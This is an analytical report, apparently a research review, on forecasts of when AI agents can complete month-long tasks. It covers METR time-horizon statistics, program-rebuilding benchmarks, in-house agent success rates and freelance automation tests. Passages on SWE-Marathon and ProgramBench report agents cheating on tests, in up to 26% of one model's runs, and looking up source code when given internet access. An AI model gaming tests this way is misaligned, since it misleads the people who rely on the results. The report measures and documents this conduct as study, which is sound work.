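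That is for a 50% success rate. At 80%, horizons in the 2025 study were four to six times shorter, and later models have shown a similar gap. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a running series of comments on LessWrong, recorded GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes, between five and six times shorter than its 50% horizon. If the ratio still holds, the leading models of November 2026 can do tasks of about seven to ten hours with 80% reliability. They would need between 4.1 and 4.7 more doublings to reach a month:

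| Doubling time | One-month horizon at 50% | One-month horizon at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | July 2027 | February to April 2028 |
| 7 months | early 2028 | April to August 2029 |

All of these dates fall before 2030, but the 80% forecast leaves much less room for a slowdown. Its date would slip past the start of 2030 if horizons took longer than about eight or nine months to double, which is only slightly slower than the average for 2019 to 2025.

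For higher success rates, the forecast depends heavily on the shape of METR's curve. If the curve has the slope implied by GPT-5's two figures, the 90% horizon is about 15 times shorter than the 50% one, or under three hours for the leading models. A 90% horizon of one month would then be six doublings away. Models would reach it in September 2028 at the recent pace, or in the spring of 2030 at the old pace. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have risen together.

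Estimates based on other benchmarks give a more optimistic starting point. Naam discusses a reconstruction that converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, into METR's time horizons. It estimates that the best 80% horizon had already reached 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. With the usual gap between 80% and 50% horizons, the 50% horizon would be 107 to 160 hours, or up to almost a month of work. Two months later, METR measured a 50% horizon of only about 40 hours. Either the gap has narrowed a great deal or, more likely, the conversion is unreliable at lengths where METR had few tasks to calibrate it.

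### Tasks that call for judgment

The extrapolation applies to checkable tasks. In the same November update, METR found that models did worse on work that needs judgment and matters for automating AI research.

In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. METR could use this work because it badly needs harder tests. The task is also fairly representative of what makes long projects difficult to delegate. Someone designing an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring, guess how a model might get around the test, and recognise when a result would mean nothing, and a program can't score how well they have done this.

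Accounts of the results differ. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Newsroom America's two statements can both be true if the bar was a minimum standard for a competent proposal and usefulness was a stricter standard, met only if METR would want to run the evaluation. Faisal's account is consistent with both if "borderline" doesn't count as clearing the bar. On any of these readings, the models have improved within a year but still don't reliably produce an evaluation that a specialist would adopt.

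In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. METR had also tested Mythos 5.1 in September on conceptual reasoning and on Sunlight, a test in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Poor performance at judging arguments matters for long projects because an agent working for a month will repeatedly have to decide whether its own reasons for a plan are good, often long before a test could show that the plan was wrong.

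None of this yields a doubling time, because nobody can convert a shift from "clearly below" to "borderline above" into hours and extrapolate from it, though such a shift in a year is progress. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. It therefore remains unclear how much of the progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models did less well on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks.

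### Disputes about the statistics

Several critics have reanalysed METR's data to test how much the trend depends on METR's methods. One concern is that METR's calculation treats the human timings as exact. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with allowances for failed attempts, tasks with few timings and tasks whose length METR had estimated. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. At the recent pace, a 10% change would move the projected date for month-long tasks, which are 2.1 doublings away, by about three weeks.

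The horizons themselves were less stable. Including people's failed attempts, which lengthens the measured task times, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. At the recent pace, that would bring a one-month horizon one or two months closer. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, and the July 2027 date would move about four months either way.

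ErnestScribbler identified one possible bias that could change the doubling time but couldn't test it without more data from METR. The people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. METR would then have understated how fast horizons grew.

Critics also dispute whether the trend is exponential. METR says on its results page that an exponential curve fits the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a fixed date. But that comparison used models released up to March 2025. Since then, horizons have doubled about twice as fast as the six-year average, so an exponential with one doubling time no longer describes the whole period well. Jonas Moss, whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, argued in February 2026 that METR's data can't distinguish between different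 trajectories.

Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten. If they are ten times too long, a one-month horizon at 80% success is another 3.3 doublings away, which adds a year to the forecast at the recent pace and nearly two years at the old one. Nguyen and Fithian fitted the success curves in two new ways, and their results for the strongest models nearly matched METR's, which gives some reason to doubt that the error is that large for those models.

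Their main criticism concerns the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. If it does, going from three minutes to 30 is as big a step for an AI as going from 30 minutes to five hours. To test this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, they replaced the logarithm in METR's curve with a flexible function:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time, as before. α is the AI model's ability, β is a slope that all the models share, and f converts human time into difficulty. If f(x) = x, the formula is METR's curve with a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian estimate the shape of f from the data, requiring only that difficulty never falls as human time increases.

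They found that f was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for an AI. Growth from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than the next tenfold increase. When they fitted the curves on some groups of tasks and predicted the results on others, their version did better than METR's on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4.

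A second version of the analysis gave each task its own difficulty and allowed for similarity between repeated attempts. When a model tried the same task several times, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. METR's curve would have predicted about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Running a model eight times on one long task therefore provides much less information than running it once on each of eight long tasks, which makes METR's shortage of long tasks more serious.

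These findings barely affect the current starting point of about 40 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth. But they point out that nothing guarantees the same relationship between task length and difficulty beyond the 30 hours that METR's tasks covered. If a month of programming is mostly a series of week-long jobs, and an agent that can do one can usually do the next, difficulty would level off again and models could go from a week to a month faster than the trend predicts. If a month's work instead depends on remembering decisions from weeks earlier, difficulty could rise steeply, and horizons could stall even while the models kept improving. METR's November suite reaches into this range, but its task lengths are largely estimates, so it is hard to distinguish a real change in difficulty from an error in those estimates.

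A more basic difficulty is that capability has no natural unit. Test scores can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, since a small rise in a score might reflect a large improvement or a trivial one. METR addresses this by using the hours that tasks take humans as its unit. Nguyen and Fithian show that this only partly solves the problem. They find that METR's published horizons match their estimates of the models' general ability on the test suite almost perfectly, and more closely than their own recalculated horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of rising ability with only approximately correct labels in hours.

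Measuring tasks in human hours also works only where human time predicts how hard a task is for an AI. It does so well on METR's software tasks, but METR researchers found little connection on tasks that involve understanding videos, and Mertens and colleagues (2026) found a weak one across a broad range of economically useful tasks. Where the connection is weak, a forecast that AI will manage "a month" by a certain date may mean little, since a model could easily do some month-long tasks while still failing at tasks that take a person an afternoon.

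## Whole programs built without human help

Giving agents a whole program to build is a more direct test of whether they can do a month of work. Several groups did this in 2026, and their results varied widely. One model rebuilt a 16,000-line program on one benchmark but failed at far smaller programs on another. Much of the difference comes from how easily an agent can check its work.

### Copying a program without seeing its code

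In June 2026 METR and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, launched MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. Its 25 target programs include file utilities, programming-language interpreters, and tools for cryptography, compression and bioinformatics. Users run each program by typing commands, and it outputs text.

In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the agent can't see the original code or use the internet, but it can run the original program with any input and gets documentation and some example tests. A typical attempt is a long cycle of trying commands on the original, studying the output, writing its own version, and running a tool that scores that version on the example tests. When the record of the agent's work outgrows the context window, the scaffold condenses the older material so that the agent can continue.

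After the agent submits, the scaffold copies its code to a separate environment and runs hundreds or thousands of tests. The new program has to print exactly what the original prints in every test. On average, 34% of the tests are new to the agent, so it can't pass by storing a table of expected answers. It also can't call the original program, because the scoring environment doesn't contain it. Epoch AI also told an agent to get a high score by cheating, and the agent failed.

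Many coding benchmarks cap each attempt at $1 to $10 of computing, even for work that would take a person weeks. MirrorCode's main experiments had no time limit and allowed a billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs, which had a different limit.

The best-known result is for gotree, a toolkit of about 16,000 lines and more than 40 commands that biologists use to work with evolutionary trees. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need between two and 17 weeks. Two weeks of a Google engineer's time, at the $144 an hour that Kwa and colleagues used, would cost about $11,500. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing on an unusual case in a command for editing dates. Under MirrorCode's rule, the task therefore counts as unsolved, though few users would notice the error.

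At launch, Opus 4.7 had solved 56% of the tasks, compared with 44% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 32% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI estimates that the best models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the largest programs, but Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the MirrorCode paper as saying that Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code. The paper counts 17 programs with at least one perfect run and another four with a run above 99%. If pkl is one of those four, both accounts are correct, since the researchers also describe gotree as rebuilt even though it failed one test. The models struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats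 Python code.

The longest attempt ran for 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. An agent can therefore keep working for most of a month, but this task was among the largest, so the attempt ended without a full solution, according to The Decoder.

Epoch AI now uses a harder version of the test for its leaderboard. It leaves out the small programs, requires each of the others to be written in two programming languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada, and stops an attempt after seven days or 10 billion tokens. The scores are not comparable with those from the launch.

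### The same job with no tests to look at

ProgramBench, which researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard released in May 2026, sets almost the same task. The agent gets a program it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and has to write a program that behaves identically. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 200 programs, and no model fully solved any of them. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

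Size can't fully explain the models' failures. Some of the targets are enormous, such as the video tool FFmpeg and the database SQLite, but the models also didn't fully solve the smallest, which has only 212 lines. The tests also seem fair. The team checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented feature.

The limit of six hours and 1,000 steps doesn't explain most of the failures. Agents ran out of time in only 1.9% of runs, and in nearly all the others they chose to stop and submitted a program that didn't work properly. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 typically issued just 17 commands and wrote almost all its code in one go. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program, about a sixty-sixth of what it spent on gotree.

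The most likely reason is that agents can't see any of the tests in ProgramBench. A MirrorCode agent can run the scoring tool and learn that, say, 140 of its tests still fail, so it can use a large budget to fix them. A ProgramBench agent can stop early without any sign that its program is incomplete. It could get the same information by comparing its program's output with the original's, but it has to decide to do that and keep going until it finds no more differences.

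Results also depend on how much reasoning effort models are set to use. ProgramBench used each company's default settings, while models on MirrorCode's leaderboard are set to reason at length where possible. Within a week of ProgramBench's release, Lieret (2026), in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, reported that GPT-5.5 had fully solved one program at each of its two highest effort settings, once in C and once in Python.

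### Projects with a deadline

SWE-Marathon, from June 2026, covers a wider range of work. Its 20 tasks include translating the Kubernetes server-management system from one programming language to another, building a chat service like Slack, and training a small language model to a set standard. The task writers estimated that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each, or between one work-week and 2.4 work-months. Month-long projects fall within this range.

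*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold five times on every task, and none succeeded in 30% or more of its attempts. The table compares its set-up with those of the two program-copying benchmarks.

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench | SWE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 25 programs | 200 programs | 20 projects |
| What defines success | The original program's output | The original program's output | Written requirements, sometimes with an existing program to match |
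| Tests the agent can see | About two-thirds | None | On most tasks, a less strict set than the final one |
| Limit on an attempt | Usually 1 billion tokens, no time limit | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | 2 to 10 hours |
| Best model at launch | 56% solved | 0% solved | Under 30% solved |

No attempt on SWE-Marathon could last longer than ten hours, which is less than Opus 4.7 took to rebuild gotree, and agents didn't know how long they had. Of 526 failures that the team analysed in detail, 31% were timeouts, and in 42% the agent submitted code that didn't work. The team found signs of poor checking in all but two of the 526, and it thinks better testing by the agent could plausibly have exposed the fault before submission.

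Long runs also tended to go wrong in characteristic ways. One agent issued the same command 877 times in a row. With one widely used scaffold, none of the 71 runs in which the software had to summarise earlier work succeeded, while 8.9% of the other runs did. Summaries may lose details that the agent needs later. Runs may also get long enough to need a summary mainly when they are already failing.

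Agents tried to cheat in 13.8% of runs, and in 10.2% they submitted work that contained the cheat. GPT-5.5 did this in 26% of its runs and Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The benchmark's checks caught all 132 submissions that the team identified. The true number could be higher, because the count would miss any cheat that left no trace.

A later result suggests that training can make models more persistent on long tasks. *Marathoner* (September 2026) described a nine-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, that beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-Marathon after training designed for very long tasks. Every model in the original test scored below 30%, so this doesn't mean the benchmark is close to solved.

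### Building from a description

Employers who commission new software usually have a description of it but no finished copy. In *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (August 2026), Chauhan, Varia and colleagues at the company Mercor tested this case by extending SWE-Marathon with 12 business applications modelled on products such as Shopify, Notion and Calendly. The agents started with an empty folder and a written specification, and never saw the tests. The best of eight models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 74% of the checks on average.

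It and the others often failed at the product's main purpose. Logging in usually worked, but in 22 of 24 attempts at the Shopify-like shop, two customers who checked out at the same moment could both buy the last item in stock. In 16 of 24 attempts at the Calendly-like scheduler, two people could book the same slot. An experienced developer would expect such problems and test for them without a reminder, but the agents apparently didn't. A demonstration with one user would not have revealed these faults.

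Other tests of this kind give better results. The best score on Vibe Code Bench, in which models build web applications, rose from below 20% to 90.35% in six months, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Mercor's lower figures are compatible with this because Mercor did not test Anthropic's Fable 5, which achieved the 90% score, and built one deliberately difficult requirement into every task. Together, the results suggest that agents have improved much faster at building the parts that most applications share than the parts that make one product different from another.

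### A compiler and two proofs

Agents have completed some of their largest projects outside benchmarks. In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code over about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000. The compiler could compile Linux, the operating system that most of the world's servers run.

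Carlini wrote none of the compiler but did a lot of the work around it. He supplied the tests, the rules by which agents claimed jobs, and the loop that restarted them. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same fault in Linux, he gave them a way to split up the problem. GCC, an established compiler, would translate most of the Linux files, and the new compiler would translate only a random selection. If the system then failed to run, the fault had to involve one of the selected files, so each agent could look for a different fault.

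The compiler passed about 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites Carlini tried, but it had serious limits. The programs it produced ran slower than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off, and it relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, which is a bad sign for projects that have to keep growing after the first month.

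Mathematics provides even larger examples. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a formal language, which allows a program called a proof assistant to check every logical step. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). The agents worked from published mathematics, whereas Andrew Wiles had to find a proof. They translated that mathematics into the formal language and filled in every step that human readers take for granted.

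A month later the company Axiom Math announced a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. The company's paper *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by staff, finished in 24 days and found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments. A person formalising ten pages every working day would need about six years.

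Both proofs would take people far more than a month of work. But they are weaker evidence about a single long task, because a proof is unusually easy to split into parts. Once the agents have fixed the exact statement of an intermediate result, one of them can prove it without knowing what the others are doing. Under METR's rule for counting tasks, a formal proof is therefore somewhere between one long task and many short ones.

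### Why an exact test makes long projects feasible

In all these successes, the agents could use software to check quickly and exactly whether a piece of work was right. They could check gotree against the original program and its tests, the compiler against GCC and the standard test suites, and the proofs with the proof assistant.

A simple calculation shows why this matters more as projects get longer. Suppose that a project has n steps and an agent gets each one wrong with probability e. After every step it runs a test that catches a share c of errors, and it repeats the step until the test finds nothing wrong. The chance that the finished project contains no errors is then

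P = ((1 − e)/(1 − ec))ⁿ

For 1,000 steps and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives these results:

| Share of errors the test catches | Chance of a project without errors |
|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% |
| All | 100% |

If a test catches every error, the length of the project hardly affects whether the agent succeeds, though longer projects cost more. If the test misses one error in ten, the agent is more likely than not to fail. In a real project, the agent's chances may be better than this because it can discover an old mistake later, or worse because it may misunderstand the task and repeat the same error at every attempt.

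Inexact tests cause a further problem when an agent works towards passing them, because it may arrive at a solution with faults the test doesn't detect. Carlini concluded from the compiler project that the test has to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

On most SWE-Marathon tasks, agents had useful tests and still failed most of the time, so a good test isn't enough by itself. But the pattern of failures suggests that to manage long projects without a ready-made test, agents would have to write good tests of their own and rely on the results. ProgramBench measures this fairly directly, because it gives the agent everything it needs to build a test but doesn't tell it to build one. Progress towards full solutions on ProgramBench is therefore more informative about open-ended work than another gain on MirrorCode.

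### Memorised code and estimated hours

All the programs in MirrorCode and ProgramBench are public, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. An agent that remembers gotree's code has a much easier job than an engineer who has never seen it.

Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt some programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild others that did, so memorisation can't explain all the results, though Epoch AI accepts that it may have helped. Yang and colleagues also tested for memorisation, by making models use a different programming language from the original. Scores fell noticeably for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, rose slightly for three OpenAI models and barely changed for the rest. If models were mainly reproducing memorised code, nearly all of their scores should have fallen.

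The typical ProgramBench solution that passed at least three-quarters of the tests had 1,173 lines in three files, while the original had 3,068 lines in 15. When the team allowed internet access in a separate experiment, it flagged three of four models for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly by looking up the source code. Tests of this kind therefore need to block internet access.

Another objection is that even models that have not memorised gotree may have seen thousands of functions like those in it. A reader of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) argued that most MirrorCode programs are collections of standard functions that an agent can write one at a time. If so, rebuilding gotree is more like many short tasks than one long one. A partial answer, from Epoch AI's description of the benchmark, is that the agent has to devise a structure for the whole program without seeing the original's.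 The objection probably applies to gotree's 40 commands, many of which are presumably largely independent, and less to an interpreter, where every feature has to work with every other.

The human times are estimates, so they are uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates that gotree would take a person two to 17 weeks, or half a work-month to four work-months. The ends of that range are about three doublings apart, or almost two years of progress at METR's original rate. The midpoint on METR's logarithmic scale is about six weeks, so an AI has probably done at least one task that would take a person a month, on the narrowest reading of the claim. That is compatible with METR's much shorter time horizon for the best models, because gotree is an unusually well-specified task.

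### Deciding what to build

Rebuilding a program leaves out much of the work that went into the original. Yang and colleagues compare running the original program to asking a product manager what should happen when a user types a certain command. A MirrorCode agent can do this as often as it likes and always gets an immediate, correct answer. Gotree's original developers had to decide which commands biologists would want, and no test could have shown whether they had chosen well.

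Tests of output also don't measure how well a program is built. A copy can match the original in every test and still run hundreds of times slower or be hard to maintain. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports results from a benchmark of smaller software tasks. GPT-5.5 passed the basic checks on 56.8% of tasks, but its score fell to 15.9% when design and taste also counted. Fable 5 scored lower than GPT-5.5 on the basic checks, at 46.5%, but higher on the stricter measure, at 29.1%. Ranking the two models only by automatic tests would therefore put them in the wrong order for an employer who has to maintain the code.

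## Success rates on real work

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at jobs their own staff give them. These jobs are real work rather than designed tests, so they can include vague requests, unfamiliar systems and ideas that turn out not to work. Agents manage much shorter tasks under these conditions than in METR's tests. How much shorter depends on the success rate a company needs and on whose working hours it uses to measure a task's length.

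### Tasks from OpenAI's researchers

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents finished tasks for its researchers without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates for two ranges of task length:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

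By October, agents were doing better on the longer tasks than they had done on the shorter ones in March.

These averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Someone watching a training run for an afternoon probably repeats the same short check many times, so METR might count the job as many short tasks rather than one long one. Inference code has to fit into a large existing system, which is closer to what makes a month-long project hard.

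Agents succeed more often when people help them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also announced there that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, because that rate counts only work done without supervision.

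The researchers value agents highly all the same. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. In October, each researcher's agents ran for an average of 45.6 hours per day, the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays. Several teams held office hours to help colleagues fix failing experiments. OpenAI says attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

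But researchers also complained about agents' judgment and "AI slop". As of August, high-level planning made up a tiny share of the text agents produced, so the data mostly cover work that a person had already decided was worth doing.

### How OpenAI measured success

OpenAI estimated how long each task would have taken a person instead of timing people. For the September report, it used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts records of work, to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by estimated length. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It updated the method for November, so the figures from the two reports don't form a single series.

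If the November method still leaves out uncertain outcomes, this probably raises the success rate, because agents tend to do best where success is easy to recognise. The time estimates could be too long or too short. Epoch AI had language models make similar estimates for code written by 41 contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and warns that such estimates are imperfect. If OpenAI's estimates are double the true times, agents' 46% success rate applies to tasks of one to two hours.

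A bigger problem is that researchers choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI warned that their choices may have changed between March and October, so the success rate could have risen even if the agents didn't improve. Suppose that researchers delegate only monitoring and inference code, and that agents succeed at 79% of the first and 25% of the second throughout that period. If monitoring makes up a tenth of the tasks, the overall success rate is 30%. If it grows to four-tenths, the rate rises to 47%.

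Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI's September report lists monitoring among the uses of agents that had grown notably since January. But researchers were also delegating more high-level work, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the agents' improvement.

Some of the rise very likely reflects real improvement in the agents, because models also improved on fixed sets of tasks in 2026. The exact amount is unknown without a comparison of March's and October's models on the same sample of tasks.

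### Why Google's and Anthropic's figures aren't comparable

Google included in-house figures in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the model it released to the public in October 2026. Ramez Naam compared them with OpenAI's, expressing both as fractions of a 26.7-hour horizon projected from benchmarks. Naam's ratios imply that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine minutes. The two companies delegate different work, so this small difference isn't evidence that OpenAI's agents are better.

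Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of work that Claude leads. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and asked an engineer whether to put it into use.

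OpenAI's percentage is the share of delegated tasks that succeed, while Anthropic's is a share of all research and development work, including the work that people keep for themselves. For example, a laboratory might have 100 equally long tasks and delegate ten of them to agents, which finish nine without help. OpenAI's method would give a success rate of 90%, but on Anthropic's measure the agents would lead about 9% of the work.

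Anthropic also weights tasks by human working time, so a few long tasks can count as much as many short ones. It relies partly on ratings by Claude, which may overrate its own contribution. The Rundown AI notes that the supervision makes Anthropic's measure different from OpenAI's too. A month-long project could count as led by Claude even if an engineer had corrected it every morning.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months shows that Anthropic's staff began handing over much larger pieces of work. But estimating Claude's time horizon would require knowing how long it can continue without a correction, which these figures don't measure.

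### Naam's case against the benchmark projections

Naam argues that the in-house records contradict forecasts that AI will soon complete tasks that take people months or years. He uses the conversion from Epoch Capabilities Index scores to METR time horizons. For models like those the companies used, the converted 80% horizon is 33 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times Google's. The 26.7 hours projected for the best model on 1 September is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in 2025, gives ratios of 111 and 114.

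He also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's in-house 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either projection. He attributes this to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks and leaving out much of the mess of real work.

One of the three reader objections that Naam lists is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be a poor basis for the comparison. This objection has some merit for his largest ratios. METR's November tests imply an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours for the leading models. Using that range instead of 26.7 hours reduces the ratio for OpenAI from 133 to between 33 and 50, which is still a large gap.

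A lead for Anthropic wouldn't explain the 33-fold difference, because that ratio compares OpenAI's agents with a projection for similar models. Anthropic may still be far enough ahead that OpenAI's and Google's records understate what the best AI can do, but making up a 33-fold difference would take five doublings, or about 18 months of progress at the recent pace. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at the top of Epoch AI's index, though Anthropic could be using stronger models internally.

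The objection about impossible tasks is much stronger. Some real requests can't succeed, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea behind an experiment is wrong. Even a perfect agent would fail these, so they limit the success rate at every task length. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks.

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose that a share u of tasks is impossible and that on the rest an agent follows METR's curve with a slope of 1. Its overall success rate on tasks of length t is then

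p = (1 − u) × h/(h + t)

where h is its 50% horizon on the tasks that are possible. If h is eight hours, a company would measure these horizons:

| Share of impossible tasks | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 6.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 15% | 5.6 hours | 30 minutes |
| 20% | 4.8 hours | none |

Impossible tasks barely affect the 50% horizon but can drastically shorten the 80% horizon. Naam's comparison uses the 80% horizon, so it is especially vulnerable to this problem.

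OpenAI's success rates show a similar pattern. Fitting METR's curve to them, with three and six hours as the middle of the two ranges, gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2.4 hours in October. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17, close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. The calculation is rough because it draws a curve through two points and extends it to much shorter tasks, but it suggests that the slow growth Naam found at 80% is compatible with rapid growth at 50%.

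Impossible tasks would produce this pattern, and so would mistakes that agents make regardless of a task's length, such as misreading the request. Knowing how often skilled people fail at the same requests would help separate the two causes.

At a 50% success rate, METR's figure of 40 hours is still about 16 times OpenAI's in-house figure of 2.4 hours. Part of the difference may be that METR counts the hours of workers with little prior context, who took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers in its 2025 study. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who already know the code, a 2.4-hour task might take a contractor 12 to 43 hours, a range that includes METR's figure.

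METR's result and OpenAI's could both be accurate if METR is measuring tasks by how long they take a newcomer and OpenAI by how long they take an experienced employee, who might finish a newcomer's week of work in a morning. This is only a possibility, since OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take.

Naam is therefore right that a company shouldn't treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job it can hand to AI. His ratios are a weaker guide to how far AI is from month-long work, because they rely on the success rate that impossible tasks distort most.

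### From in-house hours to a month

The dates in this table are illustrative calculations that assume OpenAI's estimates are accurate and in-house horizons will grow at one of the two rates METR has found for its tests: doubling every 3.6 months, the recent rate, or every seven months, the average Kwa and colleagues reported for 2019 to 2025. The 50% horizon is rounded to 2.5 hours.

| In-house horizon, October 2026 | Doublings to a work-month | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
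|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours at 50% success | 6.1 | August 2028 | spring 2030 |
| 12 minutes at 80% success | 9.7 | September 2029 | mid-2032 |

At 50% success, these dates are about one to two years later than those based on METR's November tests. With a seven-month doubling time, the projected date now falls just after the start of 2030.

In the in-house figures, the 50% horizon rose from 54 minutes in March to 2.4 hours in October, doubling about every five months. At that rate, it would reach a work-month in spring 2029. If better choices about what to delegate caused some of that growth, the true pace is slower. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 17 minutes, and extending that trend would put a month of reliable work in the 2040s. That date means little, since it depends on a difference of four minutes in a rough calculation, but it shows how much the timing depends on whether reliability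 starts to improve as fast as the 50% horizon.

If OpenAI's hours reflect how long experienced staff take, the target in the table is also harder to meet than METR's, but it is more relevant to a company deciding whether to replace an experienced employee.

### Freelance projects

Tests by outside groups avoid some of these problems, because every model attempts the same tasks and people judge the results. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects from fields including architecture, 3D design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's work on the same project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

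When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. In a later round of tests, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8%, its Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose from one project in 40 to two in five in just over a year. The Center for AI Safety improved the scaffolds between the first two rounds, so better models don't account for all of the early gains.

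This is the best evidence that rapid progress extends beyond software to work that a client would accept. The Remote Labor Index is also more realistic than two similar tests, GDPval and APEX-Agents. Epoch AI points out that its tasks come from real projects, while experts devised the tasks in the other two.

Freelance work suits agents in one respect, because a client who hires a stranger has to write down what they want and supply the necessary files, so the agent needs little unwritten knowledge. The index also doesn't yield a time horizon, since a model that scores 41% might succeed on about two-fifths of projects of every length, or on nearly all the short ones and none of the long ones. These two cases would have very different implications for month-long projects.

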